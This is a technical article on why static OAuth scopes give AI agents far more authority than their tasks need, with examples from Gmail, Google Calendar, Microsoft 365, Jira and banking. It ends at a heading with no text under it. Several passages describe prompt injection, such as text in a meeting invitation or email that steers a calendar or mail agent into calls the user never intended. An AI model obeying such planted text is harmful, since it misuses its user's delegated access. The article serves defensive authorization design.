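# Why static OAuth scopes fit open-ended AI agent tasks poorly

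## What does an OAuth scope allow, and what was it designed for?

OAuth is an open standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an online account without sharing the password. Scopes set the limits. A scope is a named permission, such as "read mail" or "view calendar events", that the program requests and the user (or, in a company, an administrator) approves. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published OAuth 2.0, the version in general use, as RFC 6749 in October 2012. Its successor, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), is still a draft. It merges the original text with later security corrections and drops the features that proved unsafe.

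Before OAuth, a person who wanted an outside program to work on her account usually gave it her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused. The program had to store the password, typically as readable text. It got far more access than it needed, and the user could not limit how long that access lasted. She could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others, and a break-in at any of them exposed everything the password protected. OAuth gives each program its own credential, which can expire and which the user can cancel without affecting the others. Even a very broad scope is therefore an improvement on sharing a password.

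### One authorization from start to finish

Suppose a small program sends its user a list of the day's appointments from Google Calendar every morning. In OAuth's terms, the user is the resource owner and the program is the client. The calendar service is the resource server, which holds the appointments and decides whether to carry out each call. Another Google service, the authorization server, signs the user in, asks for her consent and issues the credentials. Google runs both servers here, but they can belong to different organisations.

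1. Before any user arrives, the developer registers the program with Google. Google assigns it an identifier and, if it runs on a web server, a secret. The developer also names the web address to which Google should return users afterwards.
2. The user clicks "connect my calendar". The program sends her browser to the authorization server with a request that contains the program's identifier, the return address and the scopes that the developer has chosen.
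3. The authorization server signs the user in and shows her a consent screen, which names the program and lists what it wants. According to Google's *How user authorization works*, she approves each requested scope individually.
4. If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser back to the program with an authorization code. Hardt recommends that the code expire within ten minutes and forbids the program to use it twice.
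5. The program sends the code, together with its own identifier and secret, straight to the authorization server and receives an access token, the credential that it will present with each call. The token never passes through the user's browser. In Hardt's worked example it lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour.
6. The program asks the calendar service for today's appointments and attaches the access token. The calendar service checks that the token is valid, that it has not expired and that its scope covers the request. Then it returns the appointments.
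7. By the next morning the access token has expired. The program sends the authorization server a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it received along with the first access token, and gets a new access token in return. The user plays no part in this exchange and may well be asleep.

A grant is the set of scopes that the user approved for this program on this account. (The specifications also use "authorization grant" for an intermediate credential, such as the code in step 4.) The access token either contains the granted scopes in signed form or points to a record of them, but the program treats the token as an arbitrary string.

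When a program refreshes a token, the authorization server may not add a scope that the user never approved. Hardt's specification lets the program request a new token with fewer scopes than the original. If the program doesn't request fewer, it gets the full set again. OAuth has therefore always had a way to issue a token with fewer scopes than the grant, but somebody has to know which scopes to request.

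### Who decides what a scope means

The scope in step 2 is a text string. Google's string for reading appointments is `calendar.events.readonly`, with a fixed Google web address in front of it. Google's *Class CalendarService.ScopeConstants* describes it as "View events on all your calendars". The same string would mean nothing on another company's calendar service.

RFC 6749 specifies only the format of OAuth scopes. A program sends a list of case-sensitive strings separated by spaces, and each string adds to the access it requests. The strings themselves are, in Hardt's words, "defined by the authorization server". Hardt and colleagues keep this rule in the new draft, writing that "OAuth does not define any scope values". Extensions can define some scopes. For example, OpenID Connect, a standard for signing in to one site with an account from another, defines scopes for parts of a user's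 profile. For calendars, mail, files or payments, each service defines its own.

So it is Google that decides how finely a user can divide up access to her calendar. Google offers 20 scopes for the purpose, among them these:

| Scope (without the prefix) | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `calendar` | See, edit, share and permanently delete every calendar the user can access |
| `calendar.events` | View and edit events on all the user's calendars |
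| `calendar.events.readonly` | View events on all the user's calendars |
| `calendar.events.owned.readonly` | View events on calendars that the user owns |
| `calendar.addons.current.event.read` | View an event that the user opens in Google Calendar |

The list divides access fairly carefully, separating reading from writing, events from settings, and the user's own calendars from those other people share with her. But no scope on the list lets her limit access to one existing calendar by name, to one week, or to the meetings with one person. The scope for add-ons comes closest, since it applies to whichever event she has open.

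The morning program needs only today's events but receives permission to read all past and future ones. Google tells developers to choose the narrowest scope that meets their needs, partly because users more readily grant limited, clearly described scopes. Even the narrowest available scope can be much broader than the task requires.

The authorization server may ignore some or all of the scopes that a program requests, based on its own policy or the user's instructions. If it does, it must tell the program which scopes the token has. Google therefore asks developers to compare the requested scopes with the granted ones and turn off any feature whose permission was not granted.

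### Delegated power and the user's own power

A scope limits which of a user's permissions a program receives, and it cannot give the program permissions the user lacks. Hardt and colleagues describe access tokens as intended for clients "with less privileges than the user granting the access has". Google describes its broader read-only scope as covering "any calendar you can access". If the user cannot open her manager's calendar, a program acting for her cannot open it either, whatever scopes she has approved.

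A call therefore has to pass two tests. The user must have delegated this kind of action, and she must have the right to perform it on this particular object. A service that keeps its own lists of who may see what can apply the second test by looking up the user on each call. Hardt and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which the authorization server evaluates the access policy once, when it creates the token, and the resource server afterwards only validates the token. They present this as a simplification, because the company no longer has to keep the policy consistent across all its servers. With this arrangement, however, the resource server relies on an access decision made when the token was created.

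The official advice in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) goes further than the scope check in step 6. It recommends restricting each token to particular resources and actions, and having the resource server verify on every request that the token was meant for that action on that resource. A service that follows this advice will stop a calendar token from opening the address book. But neither this check nor the two tests above depends on why a program is making the call. If the grant covers editing events and the event belongs to the user, the edit goes through, whether or not she wanted it.

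The usual access token is also a bearer token, meaning that anyone who holds it can use it. Hardt acknowledges that the 2012 specification gives a resource server no way to confirm that the program presenting a token is the one that received it. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend sender-constrained tokens, which work only if the program also proves that it knows a certain secret. This protects well against theft, but not against a mistaken or manipulated call from the rightful program, which has both the token and the secret.

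### The conditions that made scopes work

The morning program's broad scope was tolerable because Google knew the program, the user was there when she gave consent, and the developer had fixed in advance what the program would do.

The first condition was weakening well before anyone connected a language model to a mailbox. Lodderstedt and colleagues write that OAuth "initially assumed static relationships" between programs and servers. A program knew the addresses of its servers from the day its developer deployed it, and trust depended on those addresses. They report that this model no longer holds. One program may now work with the servers of many providers and establish the relationship on the fly, and the IETF has written extensions to support this, including one for automatic registration.

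Hardt leaves it to the user to review the request "in the context of the current client" and to approve or refuse it. Google advises developers to request a scope when the program first needs it. In its example, an app that can save an event to a calendar should not request calendar access until the user presses "Add to Calendar", so she reads the request seconds after the action that explains it. She is present only when she consents, and refresh tokens exist so that the program can continue without her.

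No specification states the third condition, that the developer has settled the program's behaviour beforehand, so it has to be inferred from the examples and advice. Hardt's example of a client is a service that prints a user's photographs, and the OAuth 2.1 draft's is a financial management service that reads a bank's record of transactions. In both cases the user can tell from the kind of program roughly what will happen to her data. Hardt also advises programs to request tokens "with the minimal scope necessary", which assumes someone can work out what is necessary before the program runs. The developer of the morning list can do this easily, because she wrote the code and it makes one kind of call.

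The grant also allows the program to read every event the user has ever entered, but the developer wrote her code to read only one day's worth. A user who trusts the developer can accept this difference, and so can Google, because it can block a program that misbehaves.

### What changes with an agent

An agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose each action toward a goal. The model only produces text, so the agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call, such as "search mail", "create event" or "refund order". When the model's output names a tool and supplies its inputs, the program runs the function and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action based on it. This repeats until the model's output marks the goal as complete or something stops the program.

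Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic published in 2024. A service that supports MCP publishes a list of its tools, and an agent can fetch the list and call any tool on it, including ones the agent's developer had never heard of. MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth 2.1, so an agent that manages a calendar can hold the same sort of access token, scopes included, as the morning program, and get it through the same sort of consent screen.

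Suppose the user of a calendar agent types "make room on Thursday for the auditors". The agent might read Thursday's calendar, find it full, check who is attending each meeting, move two meetings and shorten a third. If one of them depends on a Wednesday meeting, it might move that meeting too. With a different week in the calendar, it would make different calls. Neither the developer nor the user can list these calls beforehand, because they depend on what the agent finds, yet someone has to choose the scopes before the user types the request.

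To let the agent handle requests like this one, a developer will ask for at least `calendar.events`, which covers every event on all the user's calendars. The agent still has that permission when the next request is only to check the time of a dentist's appointment. Security researchers call this ambient authority, power that a program can use just by naming an object and an action.

An ordinary calendar program may hold an equally broad scope, but its developer's code determines which events change, and a tester can read that code or run it repeatedly and see the same result. In the agent, a model chooses the calls, and its output varies with its input. Hardt's advice about the minimal scope still sounds right, but for an agent the minimum depends on a task that does not yet exist when the user consents.

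Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads, such as an email or a meeting description, that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It can succeed because the model receives the user's words and everyone else's as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of whose instructions to follow. Anyone who can send the user a meeting invitation can put text in front of her calendar agent, and any call the agent then makes will reach the calendar service with a valid token and a scope she approved.

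## How much more than its task can an agent do with ordinary scopes?

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) bases its case against scopes on the example of a bank customer who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. On its consent screen, the bank can ask her only whether the agent may make transfers, so it never learns that she authorised a single transfer of $100 to Bob. If she refuses the permission because it is too broad, the agent cannot do the task.

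Transferring money is a method, and "transfer $100 to Bob" is a call, meaning one use of the method with its details filled in. (Sharma and colleagues use the words "operator" and "operation".) A task consists of calls, but scopes usually permit methods, so the bank would accept a transfer of any amount to any recipient.

A grant's footprint is every call that the services would carry out for its holder. It is limited by the scopes, the user's own rights, and any rule that a service applies to everyone. If the bank refuses all transfers above $500, those transfers fall outside the footprint, but a $499 transfer is still inside it even if the user asked for only $100.

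If F is the set of calls in the footprint and T is the set of calls the task needs, the excess authority is F \ T, the calls in the footprint that the task does not need. The task fails if the grant leaves out any call it needs, so a developer has to choose scopes that make T \ F, the set of missing calls, empty. Since each scope covers whole methods, F \ T is then usually large.

Sharma and colleagues simulated calls that kept the method the user had approved but changed the amount or the recipient. Scope-based authorization allowed all of them. This follows directly from what a scope check compares, so it confirms that an agent can do more than its task but doesn't show how often a real agent would.

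People word their requests loosely, so the calls a task "needs" may be too vague to subtract from the calls its scopes allow. Sharma and colleagues reply that vagueness is a separate problem, because even "transfer exactly $100 to Bob" requires permission to send any amount to anyone. Their reply is right for the transfer, but it applies less clearly to the earlier request to make room on Thursday for the auditors, which several different sets of calls could satisfy. The excess there has no exact size, though it still includes calls such as deleting all of next month's meetings.

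### Ten emails in a mailbox of 40,000

Suppose a user has 40,000 messages in her Gmail account and asks an agent to summarise her ten newest unread emails. (The numbers are invented.) The agent needs about eleven calls: one to list the unread messages and ten to open one message each. Google publishes a table of Gmail's scopes, and none of them limits access by number, by date or by whether a message is unread. The scopes that come closest to the task are these:

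| Scope | Does it cover the task? | What else it permits |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | No, because it leaves out the body of each message | Viewing the labels and headers, such as sender and subject, of all 40,000 messages |
| `gmail.addons.current.message.readonly` | Only inside a Gmail add-on, and only while the add-on is running | Viewing other messages in the same way |
| `gmail.readonly` | Yes | Reading the other 39,990 messages and the account's settings |
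| `gmail.modify` | Yes | Reading the other 39,990 messages, and writing and sending email |
| The full-access scope | Yes | All of the above, and permanently deleting every message without passing through the trash |

Google also offers scopes for other jobs, such as `gmail.send` and `gmail.labels`, and a second scope that lets an add-on view messages.

`gmail.readonly` is the narrowest scope that lets an agent do this job on its own. It opens 40,000 messages to the agent, of which 39,990 (99.975%) are excess. Counting messages understates the excess, because the scope that permits the one listing call the task needs also lets the agent search the mailbox for terms like "password reset" or "test results".

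Counting excess calls is of limited use in comparing scopes. `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.modify` open the same number of messages, but `gmail.modify` also permits sending any text to any address, so the number of excess calls no longer has a useful upper bound. A single email to the wrong person can also do more harm than reading a thousand old newsletters, so it makes more sense to compare scopes by the worst calls they permit than by the number of calls. Excess reading still does some harm. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025), a paper on a protocol through which agents pass tasks to one another, describes an agent that books a holiday and sees the user's whole calendar, including her medical appointments. The example is invented, but the calendar scopes that Google offers make it plausible. The agent does nothing wrong, yet the user has disclosed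 far more than a booking requires.

Google classes `gmail.readonly` as "restricted", its label for scopes that give wide access to user data. An app that requests a restricted scope has to pass an additional review, and also a security assessment if it stores the data on its servers or transmits it. Such a review can screen out careless developers and dishonest products, but it takes place before the agent is given any task.

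Google recommends three scopes for most uses, all of which it classes as non-sensitive. One lets an add-on view messages when the user interacts with the add-on. Like Google's "Add to Calendar" example, this scope ties the permission to something the user has just done, so it works only while she is at the screen. If she wants the summary ready at breakfast, the agent has to read her mail while she sleeps, which means granting `gmail.readonly` after all.

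### Is a scoped token ambient authority?

The term "ambient authority" comes from research on capability security, in which a program can act on an object only if it holds a capability, a reference that both identifies the object and carries permission to use it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defends this approach against the common view that it is formally equivalent to keeping lists of who may do what.

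Opening a file on an ordinary computer is the standard example of ambient authority, where a program only has to name an object and an action. The program gives the operating system a file name, which carries no permission. The operating system opens the file if the program is running under the account of a user who may read it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (2016), a blog summary of the 2003 paper of the same name, reports the paper's conclusion that such systems are prone to confused deputies (programs led into using their powers for someone who lacks them) and cannot give a newly started program only the privileges it needs.

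A coding agent that runs on its user's computer fits the definition exactly. *Zero Ambient Authority*, an essay from grith, a company that sells a security proxy for such agents, says that the agent inherits the user's whole session, including every file she can read. That description is accurate for any program that runs under the user's account without further restrictions.

An agent that holds only a `gmail.readonly` token has far less power than one with full access to the user's computer. With OAuth, a program must present a token for whatever it wants to use, and a calendar token does not give access to the mailbox.

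Within the scope, however, the token works just as the user's account does in the file example. Every Gmail message has an identifier, which is an ordinary string. The agent can supply the identifier of this morning's newest email or of a doctor's letter from six years ago, and the same token opens both. The language model usually doesn't handle the token. The surrounding program attaches it to whatever call the model's output names, so the model only has to name an object and an action. A scoped token is thus an explicit permission at the boundary of the scope and ambient authority inside it. This matters more when the scope covers more, and `gmail.readonly` covers the whole mailbox.

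In a capability design, the agent would receive ten references, each opening one email. Text hidden in the third email might still lead the agent to try to open the doctor's letter, but the attempt would fail because the agent has no reference to it. Another component would need the power to list the mailbox and pick out the ten messages. It could be a few lines of ordinary code that choose the ten newest unread messages, whatever the emails contain.

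### Why the excess mattered less in a fixed program

Services that connect one online account to another have held broad tokens for years. One of the best known is IFTTT ("If This Then That"), whose users write rules such as "if I post a picture to Instagram, save it to my Dropbox". Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2018), in *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, found that the token IFTTT obtained for a user's Google Drive could delete her files. IFTTT had deliberately left deletion out of the Drive actions it offered because it considered the risk of losing data too great, so no rule a user wrote could make it delete a file. To use the token's permission to delete, someone would first have had to break into IFTTT or steal the token.

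The code also fixed the details of each call. In another of their examples, a rule emails every new item on a shopping list to one address. The user enters the address when she writes the rule, and nothing later added to the list can change it.

An agent's developer can copy the first of these restrictions by giving the agent no tool for deleting files. Whether well-designed tools can make up for coarse scopes is a large, separate question. But the second restriction disappears when the model fills in the details of a call. An agent with an email tool chooses the recipient and the text each time, whereas a fixed program uses the same known part of its footprint every day.

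Open-ended tasks also make the grant larger. Suppose the owner of the 40,000 emails has the agent summarise her unread mail on Monday, reply to her landlord on Tuesday and clear out old newsletters on Wednesday. A program built just for Monday's job could use `gmail.readonly`. The agent also needs to send mail on Tuesday and change messages on Wednesday. Its developer doesn't know which requests will come, so they are likely to ask for `gmail.modify` at the start. In the notation above, the grant has to cover T for every task the user might set, including every step each task might involve. On Monday the permissions for Tuesday and Wednesday are excess. The more kinds of work an agent can do, the larger the excess during any one of them. A developer can reduce it by asking for more scopes only when a task requires them, but each request interrupts the user.

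IFTTT faced a milder form of the same pressure. A user approved its access once for each service, and every rule she wrote afterwards relied on that approval. Fernandes and colleagues explain that this forced IFTTT to request scopes powerful enough for every operation it supported, and possibly for operations it might add later. They expected the alternative, a new consent screen for each rule, to drastically increase the number of prompts. IFTTT could at least consult a finite list of its own triggers and actions, while the developer of a general-purpose agent has to guess which operations it will need.

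### Over-broad grants in the field

Researchers have measured over-broad grants in several kinds of ordinary software. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) studied third-party apps for Microsoft 365. They crawled more than 8,000 apps and obtained a description and a list of requested permissions for 1,069 of them. Microsoft's system has more than 300 permissions, and each app requested between 1 and 32.

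Some of these permissions give an app more access than a Gmail user can approve for her own account. Microsoft's delegated permissions let an app act for a signed-in user and open only what that user may open. Its application permissions give an app access across the whole organisation. They involve no user, so no user's rights limit them, and they usually require an administrator's consent.

No one has a list of the permissions each app should have, so Longo and colleagues compared each app with similar ones. They sorted the apps by description into 24 topics and ran three anomaly-detection algorithms within each topic. All three algorithms flagged the same 139 apps (13%) as having unusual permissions.

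That 13% counts apps with unusual permissions, not apps with too much access. Some flagged apps requested less access than their peers. Another, Brochesia, was flagged because it requested only permissions confined to a particular team, which few apps do. The method also misses excess access that is common across a category. HubSpot and Applauz, whose descriptions present them as notification tools, requested permission to read Teams conversations but ranked among the least anomalous apps because many notification tools do the same.

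Longo and colleagues inspected eight flagged apps by hand and judged that six had permissions that looked excessive, although their notes on each app support only about four. Vacation Tracker, which manages paid leave, could change calendar events for every user in the organisation. Officely, a desk-booking tool, could delete any chat message in the organisation. The project-management platform monday.com had requested permission to change how all users prove their identity at sign-in. Longo and colleagues examined only what the apps requested and did not observe what any app did with its access.

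They also had a language model, GPT-5.2, compare apps' permissions with their descriptions. For the most anomalous apps, it most often judged the permissions consistent with the app's purpose but risky, typically because they covered far too much. Mindomo, a mind-mapping app, needs to save files, and the permission it requested covers every file in the organisation. The method was the right one, but nearly all of the calls the permission allowed were unnecessary, as in the mailbox example.

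In an older study of IFTTT, Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (*Decoupled-IFTTT*, 2017) obtained tokens with the same scopes that IFTTT received and tried them on 941 functions of 24 connected services. They ran each function once with a valid token and once with a deliberately broken one, then compared the error messages to tell a refused permission from a badly formed request. For 18 of the 24 services (75%), the token gave access to functions that none of IFTTT's triggers or actions used. Across all 24, IFTTT did not use about 66% of the functions it could reach. These percentages come from a preprint of the 2018 paper, which itself presents three of the services as case studies and disclaims any attempt to be exhaustive.

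The 24 services were not a random sample. IFTTT connected to 297 services in April 2016, and the researchers could measure 69 of them in this way. They deliberately included all 16 of those 69 that controlled physical devices. However, their totals are a lower bound for the services they tested, because they counted a function as unneeded only if it clearly had no part in any trigger or action.

IFTTT could not have avoided much of the excess. Of the 128 services whose consent process Fernandes and colleagues recorded, 107 used either no scope or a single opaque one, such as "ifttt", and 122 let the user approve only everything or nothing. The preprint also counts functions, which correspond to methods. If the researchers had counted calls instead, even the six services with no measured excess would have had some, because a token that can add a row to any spreadsheet can do more than a rule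 that writes to one spreadsheet needs.

Writers on OAuth often cite a figure of about 18.5% for excessive scopes. It comes from Dimova, Van Goethem and Joosen (2023), *Everybody's Looking for SSOmething*, who visited 100,000 popular websites in October 2021 and found login buttons such as "log in with Google" on 6,211 of them. Of those sites, 1,151 (18.53%) requested at least one scope beyond the minimum that the login provider offered. The figure therefore describes websites that use OAuth for login, and a scope beyond the minimum may still be necessary. A dating site, for example, may have a good reason to ask for a user's age. Twitter offered only three levels of access at the time, and 75% of the sites with a Twitter login requested more than the lowest.

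To find out how many sites needed the extra scopes, Dimova and colleagues picked 100 of them at random and logged in after cutting the request down to the minimum. On 65 sites nothing changed. Another 24 asked the user to type in the missing information, but 8 of these asked for it even when granted the full set of scopes, so they were apparently not using what they received. On the remaining 11, the login failed or produced an error message. The researchers checked only the page that appeared after login, so some of the 65 sites may have used the extra data elsewhere.

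A developer can run the same experiment on any fixed program by removing a scope, trying every feature, and seeing what breaks. With an agent, the result would depend on which requests the developer thought to try. For example, an agent without permission to send email can summarise messages but will fail when its user asks it to reply.

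## Why not write finer scopes?

If a "make transfers" scope is too broad, the bank could split it into narrower scopes. Its transfer method takes the account to pay from, the recipient and the amount. Suppose a customer has 3 accounts and pays 50 people, and the bank divides amounts up to $2,000 into 20 bands of $100. Covering every combination would take 3 × 50 × 20 = 3,000 scopes for one method and one customer. This growth in the number of scopes is usually called scope explosion.

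Each addition creates many new scopes because the bank needs one for every combination. A 51st recipient adds 60 scopes. If the bank also wants to distinguish one-off payments from weekly and monthly ones, the total rises to 9,000. These scopes are still inexact. A scope for $100 to $200 lets an agent that should send Bob $140 send him $199. Even without separating payments by frequency, naming every amount to the cent would replace the 20 bands with 200,000 values and require 30 million scopes. An agent with the right scope could also make the same transfer five times unless the bank adds another rule.

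The bank could instead write one scope for each value, which needs only 3 + 50 + 20 = 73 scopes, but these wouldn't connect an amount to a recipient. Suppose the customer wants to pay Bob $100 and her landlord $1,500. She would grant "pay Bob", "pay the landlord", "up to $100" and "up to $1,500", and the agent could then send Bob $1,500.

### Values that nobody knows when the user consents

Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes, however fine, cannot close the gap because possible call arguments multiply, quantities are continuous, and the agent computes some values during the task, sometimes with data from another company's server.

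The bank ends up with 3,000 scopes, or 30 million once quantities are included, because every combination has its own name. A parameterised scope avoids this. The bank publishes one template, "transfer up to [amount] from [account] to [recipient]", and the program fills in the blanks when it asks for consent. The customer then reads "transfer up to $100 from checking to Bob". In 2023 the IETF published a standard along these lines, Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a program send such details in its request. Macaroons, an older token design, carry conditions such as "amount at most $100" to similar effect.

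Sharma and colleagues object that every call would still need its own authorisation, so the user would end up confirming each step. The objection is weak for the transfer to Bob, which involves only one sensitive call, so the bank asks the user one question that states the transfer she asked for. The objection is stronger for longer tasks. Of the 100 tasks in the test set they built, 44 need at least three tool calls and 26 need at least five. Even then, a program can put several payments into one request if it knows all the values at that point.

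Finer scopes often can't express the limit a task needs. One published example is the instruction "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". If the customer's Citi credit card balance is $400, Chase should accept a payment of $100 and refuse one of $101. But neither she nor Chase knows the figure when she gives the instruction. The agent has to get the balance from Citi, divide it by four and pass the result to Chase, which can't check where the number came from. A parameterised scope can set a limit of "$100", but it can't express "a quarter of whatever Citi reports".

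She could set a ceiling instead, such as "up to $500 from checking to my Citi card". That still allows more than the task needs, but the money can only go towards her own debt, so the worst call the scope permits would do little harm. A ceiling works less well when the recipient isn't known in advance. Another of their tasks asks the agent to refund $10 that the user has just received from a friend, whose account number appears only in the list of recent transactions. Until the agent has read that list, the scope has to allow a payment to anyone. This hardly matters for $10, but it would matter if the refund were a rental deposit.

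Conditions raise a similar difficulty. If the customer says to pay only when her balance is above $1,000, the agent might skip the check and send a payment with the right amount and recipient. Sharma and colleagues wrote 634 calls to test PAuth, their system in which each service works out the expected calls from the text of the task. Each test call departs from its task by changing an argument, using a tool the task doesn't need, or skipping a condition. Ordinary scopes would probably stop an unneeded tool if the grant left out its method. Parameterised scopes would probably also stop a changed argument if its proper value was known at consent, but both would probably miss a skipped condition.

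Asking the user to approve every call with its final values would be exact, but Sharma and colleagues expect people to tire of checking low-level calls and switch on automatic approval.

### What a long catalogue costs

Atlassian, the company behind the project tracker Jira, has tried finer scopes. Its *Jira scopes for OAuth 2.0 (3LO) and Forge apps* lists 6 "classic" scopes and 177 "granular" ones. With the classic scopes, an app that only attaches its own properties to issues (Jira's word for tasks and bug reports) would request `write:jira-work`, which also covers deleting issues. The granular list has a scope just for writing issue properties, and separate scopes for reading, writing and deleting such things as avatars, dashboards and screen tabs.

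In 2022 the company told developers to move to the granular scopes within six months. Daehne, the product manager in charge, announced the change in *Action required*, and developers replied with concerns about existing users. Changing an app's scopes always requires new consent, so a developer who switched would cut off each customer until that customer went through the consent screen again. One developer had hundreds of customers with background automations that nobody had looked at for a long time, and expected every automation to stop at once. Others couldn't tell which scopes they needed. Some calls listed several, and Daehne confirmed that a call fails if the app lacks any one of them. Developers also asked for a tool to find scopes an app no longer used, since otherwise they would have to recheck the documentation for every call.

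Atlassian paused the rollout. A staff member later wrote in Atlassian's *App Access to Data* that the company "went too deep with granular scopes", that this had confused customers in particular, and that it was considering 20 to 30 per product. The Jira documentation recommends using classic scopes wherever they are available and keeping each app below 50 scopes.

Some services enforce limits on scopes rather than just recommending them. Amazon Cognito is a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that companies use to sign in users and issue tokens. According to AWS's *Quotas in Amazon Cognito*, a company can define at most 100 scopes for each resource server and give one program at most 50, and AWS does not raise either limit on request. The bank would have to register 30 resource servers to hold the scopes for one customer's transfers, and her agent could hold at most one in sixty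 of them.

Microsoft limits the list of scopes in one grant to 3,850 characters. A scope such as `transfer:checking:bob:100-200` takes up 30 characters, including the space that separates it from the next, so the list has room for about 130 of the bank's scopes. An administrator seems to have run into this limit. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How Permissions Creep Can Halt the Microsoft Graph PowerShell SDK* (2026) describes a Microsoft command-line app that collected permissions over several years until it had 140 and could not add more. Sign-in then failed with an error message that the user had cancelled it. In another organisation the same app reached 146. The article attributes the failure to a bug, but 3,850 characters shared among 140 names is about 27 each, close to the length of a typical Microsoft permission name. A character limit would also explain why the number varied.

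These limits matter most for a general-purpose agent, which needs many fine scopes to cover whatever its user might ask. In *Increase or Eliminate the 50-Scope Limit for Granular Scoped API Tokens*, Vivin, a customer of Atlassian's document product Confluence, tells the company that the full set of calls needs at least 57 granular scopes, while a token can carry only 50. This is one customer's count, and a token with all those scopes would restrict very little. But part of Confluence accepts only granular scopes, so the customer can't use a few broad ones instead.

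Users also have to review a long list of scopes. Atlassian considered letting developers request a bundle of granular scopes under one name, and rejected the idea partly because customers might approve the bundle without reviewing its contents. But if the consent screen lists every scope, a person who wants her agent to get on with a task is unlikely to read 50 lines about dashboard properties and default share scopes before she clicks "accept".

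Finally, the meaning of a scope can change after the user has approved it. Atlassian warns that a scope may open unfinished or non-public parts of its service, which it may later change or remove, and that some scopes automatically include others. When the company interviewed ten of its partners about new designs, they saw advantages in both broad and narrow scopes. An app with broad scopes is less likely to need customers' consent again when it changes what it does, while having one scope for each kind of call lets everyone see what a change affects. A broad scope may therefore grow without the user being asked, but with narrow scopes she gets another consent screen whenever her agent needs something new.

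### One scope for each tool

Agents reach services through tools, so a natural way to write finer scopes is to give each tool its own. An agent then needs one scope to call `get_employees` and another to call `update_employee_mood`. *Per-Tool OAuth Scopes for MCP, Derived from Your Schema*, by Soormally, an engineer at the software company WunderGraph, describes how the company added per-tool scopes to its product. The product's first version let every connected agent use every tool, so an assistant that only read statistics had the same access as an administrator's agent.

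A separate list of which tool needs which scope takes work to maintain and goes out of date when somebody changes a tool. WunderGraph computes the scopes instead. Its product serves data through GraphQL, a query language in which a program names each field it wants, such as an employee's start date. A schema describes all the fields, and its maintainers can mark a field with the scopes needed to read or change it. Each tool is a stored GraphQL query. When the server starts, it combines the scope requirements of all the fields in each tool's query. If an agent writes its own query, the server checks the requirements of that query's fields in the same way when it arrives.

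Combining requirements is more complicated than adding up a list, because a field may accept alternatives. In Soormally's example, one field requires `read:fact` or `read:all`. Another requires either `read:all` or both `read:employee` and `read:private`. A tool that uses both fields therefore has 2 × 2 = 4 acceptable combinations. Suppose that the agent's token already contains `read:employee` and `read:private`:

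| Acceptable combination | Scopes the agent still lacks |
|---|---|
| `read:fact`, `read:employee`, `read:private` | `read:fact` |
| `read:fact`, `read:all` | `read:fact`, `read:all` |
| `read:all`, `read:employee`, `read:private` | `read:all` |
| `read:all` | `read:all` |

The server refuses the call and returns the combination of scopes the agent should request. It chooses the combination with the fewest missing scopes, breaking ties by list order. Here the agent lacks one scope from each of three combinations, and the server selects the one that needs `read:fact` only because it comes first. Counting missing scopes gives `read:fact` and `read:all` equal weight, although the second presumably grants far more access. If the combination that needs `read:all` had come first, the same rule would have selected it.

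Per-tool scopes do help, though it is a little hard to tell how much, since Soormally is describing his company's own product and reports no measurements. An agent that has only the scope for `get_employees` cannot change anything, whatever text it reads. But per-tool scopes still grant excess access because they don't restrict a tool's arguments. With the scope for `update_employee_mood`, an agent asked to update one person's entry can update everyone's.

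### One request for a whole workflow

Narrow scopes also mean more consent requests. If each tool has its own scope and the agent requests it on first use, a task that uses six tools may require six consent screens. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes combining these requests. It is an Internet-Draft by two Huawei employees, a proposal submitted to the IETF and not a standard.

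MCP has no standard way for a server to publish the scopes that each of its tools needs, so an agent typically finds out when a call fails. Jia and Peng would add an optional entry to each tool's description, with the required scopes and the address of the authorization server. The agent then works as follows:

1. It fetches the descriptions of the tools.
2. It goes through the steps of its plan and finds out which authorization server is responsible for each.
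3. For each authorization server, it collects the scopes that the steps require and removes duplicates. It may also drop a scope that another one includes.
4. It asks the user for consent once per authorization server.
5. It carries out the plan with the tokens it has received.

In their example, the agent reads a document, updates it and creates calendar events, which requires `drive.read`, `drive.write` and `calendar.write`. If the service's write scope includes read access, the agent requests only `drive.write` and `calendar.write`, on one consent screen. The user answers one prompt instead of a possible three, and the task doesn't stop halfway because a permission is missing.

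Combining the scopes needed at each step does not make the grant smaller, and on the available evidence it rarely makes it larger. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, simulated 23,448 workflows of two to eight methods, each within one Google service. A program that took the narrowest sufficient scope at every step ended up with the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8 to 99.5% of cases. The workflows were artificial and used only Google services, so the figure may not carry over to other services or to tasks that span several. But it suggests that an agent usually ends up with the same scopes whether it asks step by step or asks for everything at the start.

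With a combined request, the agent holds the permission for the last step while it is still reading its first document, and it keeps that permission even if the task ends early. Jia and Peng call this residual privilege and recommend that the agent trade its token for a narrower one after each step and revoke the last one at the end. They also warn of "user blind signing", where the user approves a long combined list without understanding it. To address this, they propose a screen that groups the scopes by step and may ask for separate confirmation of the dangerous ones.

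The larger limitation is that the agent needs a plan before it can add up the scopes. This works for a workflow that a person has laid out, or a short task that a model can plan in full. But when the calendar agent has to make room on Thursday, its plan depends on what is in the calendar. It can request scopes for every branch it might take, which results in a broad grant again, or request them as it goes, which means more consent screens. The draft requires agents to be able to request scopes as they go. `drive.write` is also still the ordinary scope, so an agent that updates one document can overwrite others.

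### The case for refining anyway

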